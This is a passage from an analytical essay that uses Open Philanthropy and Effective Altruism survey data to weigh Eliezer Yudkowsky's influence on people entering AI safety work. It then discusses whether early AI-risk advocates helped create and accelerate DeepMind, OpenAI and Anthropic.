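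The answers also suggest that many people came to these ideas in more than one way. Thirteen of the 217 had found two sets of them separately, such as Bostrom's work and effective altruism, and Rose guessed that the true number was much higher because respondents had not really been asked about this. Without one set, these people might still have got involved through the other.

Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023. The table's middle column, from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, shows how many of 329 people put each item among their top four influences without being given a list. The right-hand column, which Lightcone Infrastructure published, shows how many, to the nearest five, put it in their top four after Open Philanthropy had asked about many items by name.

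| Influence | Named without a list | Chosen after a list |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 70 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 45 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 60 |

When respondents answered without a list, 11 per cent named Yudkowsky's writing, more than named any other author's. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, came next with 5 per cent, and Bostrom had 4 per cent. Providing a list made little difference to Yudkowsky's count, but it nearly doubled the count for 80,000 Hours and more than quadrupled the count for Open Philanthropy, which ran the survey. People who named Yudkowsky evidently did not need reminding, so they were probably not doing it out of politeness. Still, nearly nine in ten respondents did not put him among their top four.

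That share may leave out some indirect influence. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the essay's author that he read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He then described a summer camp, a university group, a call with 80,000 Hours and several internships. Until that call he had expected to go into finance. Someone like Nanda might well give all four places in the survey to the later steps, although he might never have reached them without the novel.

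The 2023 survey mainly recorded influences from 2020 to 2022, so it would also have missed much of the effect of Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post of April 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who would not have been surprised if most people who entered alignment in the following year did so mainly because of that post. He based this on occasional conversations with newcomers.

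### Whom the surveys leave out

The people Open Philanthropy chose in 2020 were not typical even of those interested in AI risk. According to Open Philanthropy, 61 per cent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and 39 per cent had or were working towards a doctorate. Some of the advisers who suggested names worked at organisations on the list, and leaders of several listed organisations, including MIRI, had commented on the design.

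More seriously, nearly everyone in the sample was a success story. Rose warns that we can learn very little from the survey about people who started towards this work and turned away, or whom the community put off altogether. This matters for Yudkowsky in particular because organisations and writings connected with the rationalist community, which grew up around his blog, drew negative responses more often than the others did, even from people who had stayed. If he put some able researchers off entirely, the survey would have missed them.

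Answers also depended on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had named one organisation or piece of writing among the most important things in their lives, then preferred a different one when choosing from the list. These respondents were careful, and Open Philanthropy had paid them to think about causes for three hours. A chief executive's Twitter post is unlikely to be more reliable.

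The Effective Altruism Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reaches more people but asks a different question, which is how they first heard of effective altruism. It is open to anyone in the movement, including people who mainly give to global health charities. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss report that 22.6 per cent of respondents first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 13.5 per cent from 80,000 Hours and 13.1 per cent from a book, article or blog post. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel was the most mentioned book after those by Singer and MacAskill.

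The share of respondents who first encountered the movement through LessWrong had been falling since the survey began in 2014, and people who joined earlier were more likely to have come through it. Yudkowsky's blog was therefore probably more important to the movement in its early years, when it was small, than it is now. But the share could also have fallen because other routes grew, or because LessWrong readers stopped seeing the survey. Turnout has also varied, from just over 2,000 people in 2020 to more than 3,500 in 2022. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports roughly 1,850 respondents for the 2024 results on priorities.

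None of these surveys can be used to check what Altman wrote about OpenAI or DeepMind. Open Philanthropy's respondents were mostly researchers and organisers early in their careers, and on average they first encountered these ideas in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded and five years after DeepMind was. The surveys do support a narrower reading of Altman's remark that Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested, in which "us" means people who now work on the risks.

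### Whether the warnings built the companies

Some people who came to worry about AI because of Yudkowsky may have gone on to speed up its development. Michael Nielsen made this claim about DeepMind and OpenAI, and Alexander Berger repeated it in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. Berger was explaining why he preferred to improve the present world in identifiable ways, and he said he had not seen effective altruists think hard about this possibility.

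Nielsen's claim is broader than Altman's, because it covers everyone who raised the alarm, and it is easier to support. People who worried about AI clearly put money and effort into the companies that were building it. The Summit gave DeepMind's founders an audience, Musk and Tallinn invested in the company, and fear of what Google might do with AGI helped to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

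It is much less clear that they brought AGI closer. Such companies may have been coming anyway, since Hassabis's ambition and Legg's forecast both predated the Summit, and by late 2012 Google was paying millions for a handful of experts in neural networks. But even then, the companies might have been founded later.

The whole field would probably have been delayed less than any one company. If DeepMind had started two years later, some of the researchers it hired would have spent those years doing similar work elsewhere. But for anyone who thinks safety research needs to be done before AGI arrives, a delay of even a few months could matter.

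This reply reduces the credit as well as the blame. If AGI companies were inevitable, Yudkowsky did little harm by inspiring their founders, but he also can't have done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

Others accept that the warnings helped to create the companies and think the world is better off for it. In their view, someone was going to lead the field, and founders who had thought about extinction were better than a financial firm or technology giant that had not. Some LessWrong readers credit Yudkowsky for this. The argument holds only if the founders' worries changed what their companies did and continued to do so as the companies grew. There is some evidence that they did, since DeepMind had a safety group from the start and OpenAI hired many people who cared about the risks.

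But the comparison with the technology giants has become harder, because Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI later took large investments from Microsoft. Several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers left around the end of 2020, and some of them founded Anthropic with Amodei. A careful new company can also speed up a race by giving the existing companies another rival. Even Lightcone Infrastructure said in a fundraising appeal that its wider community had done harm comparable in size to the good, and that it was unclear which was greater.

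Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey can't settle this, because it measured help to careers that Open Philanthropy already thought valuable. OpenAI scored well as an influence, mostly because its employees said working there had increased the good they could do, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had given many of those employees extra weight.
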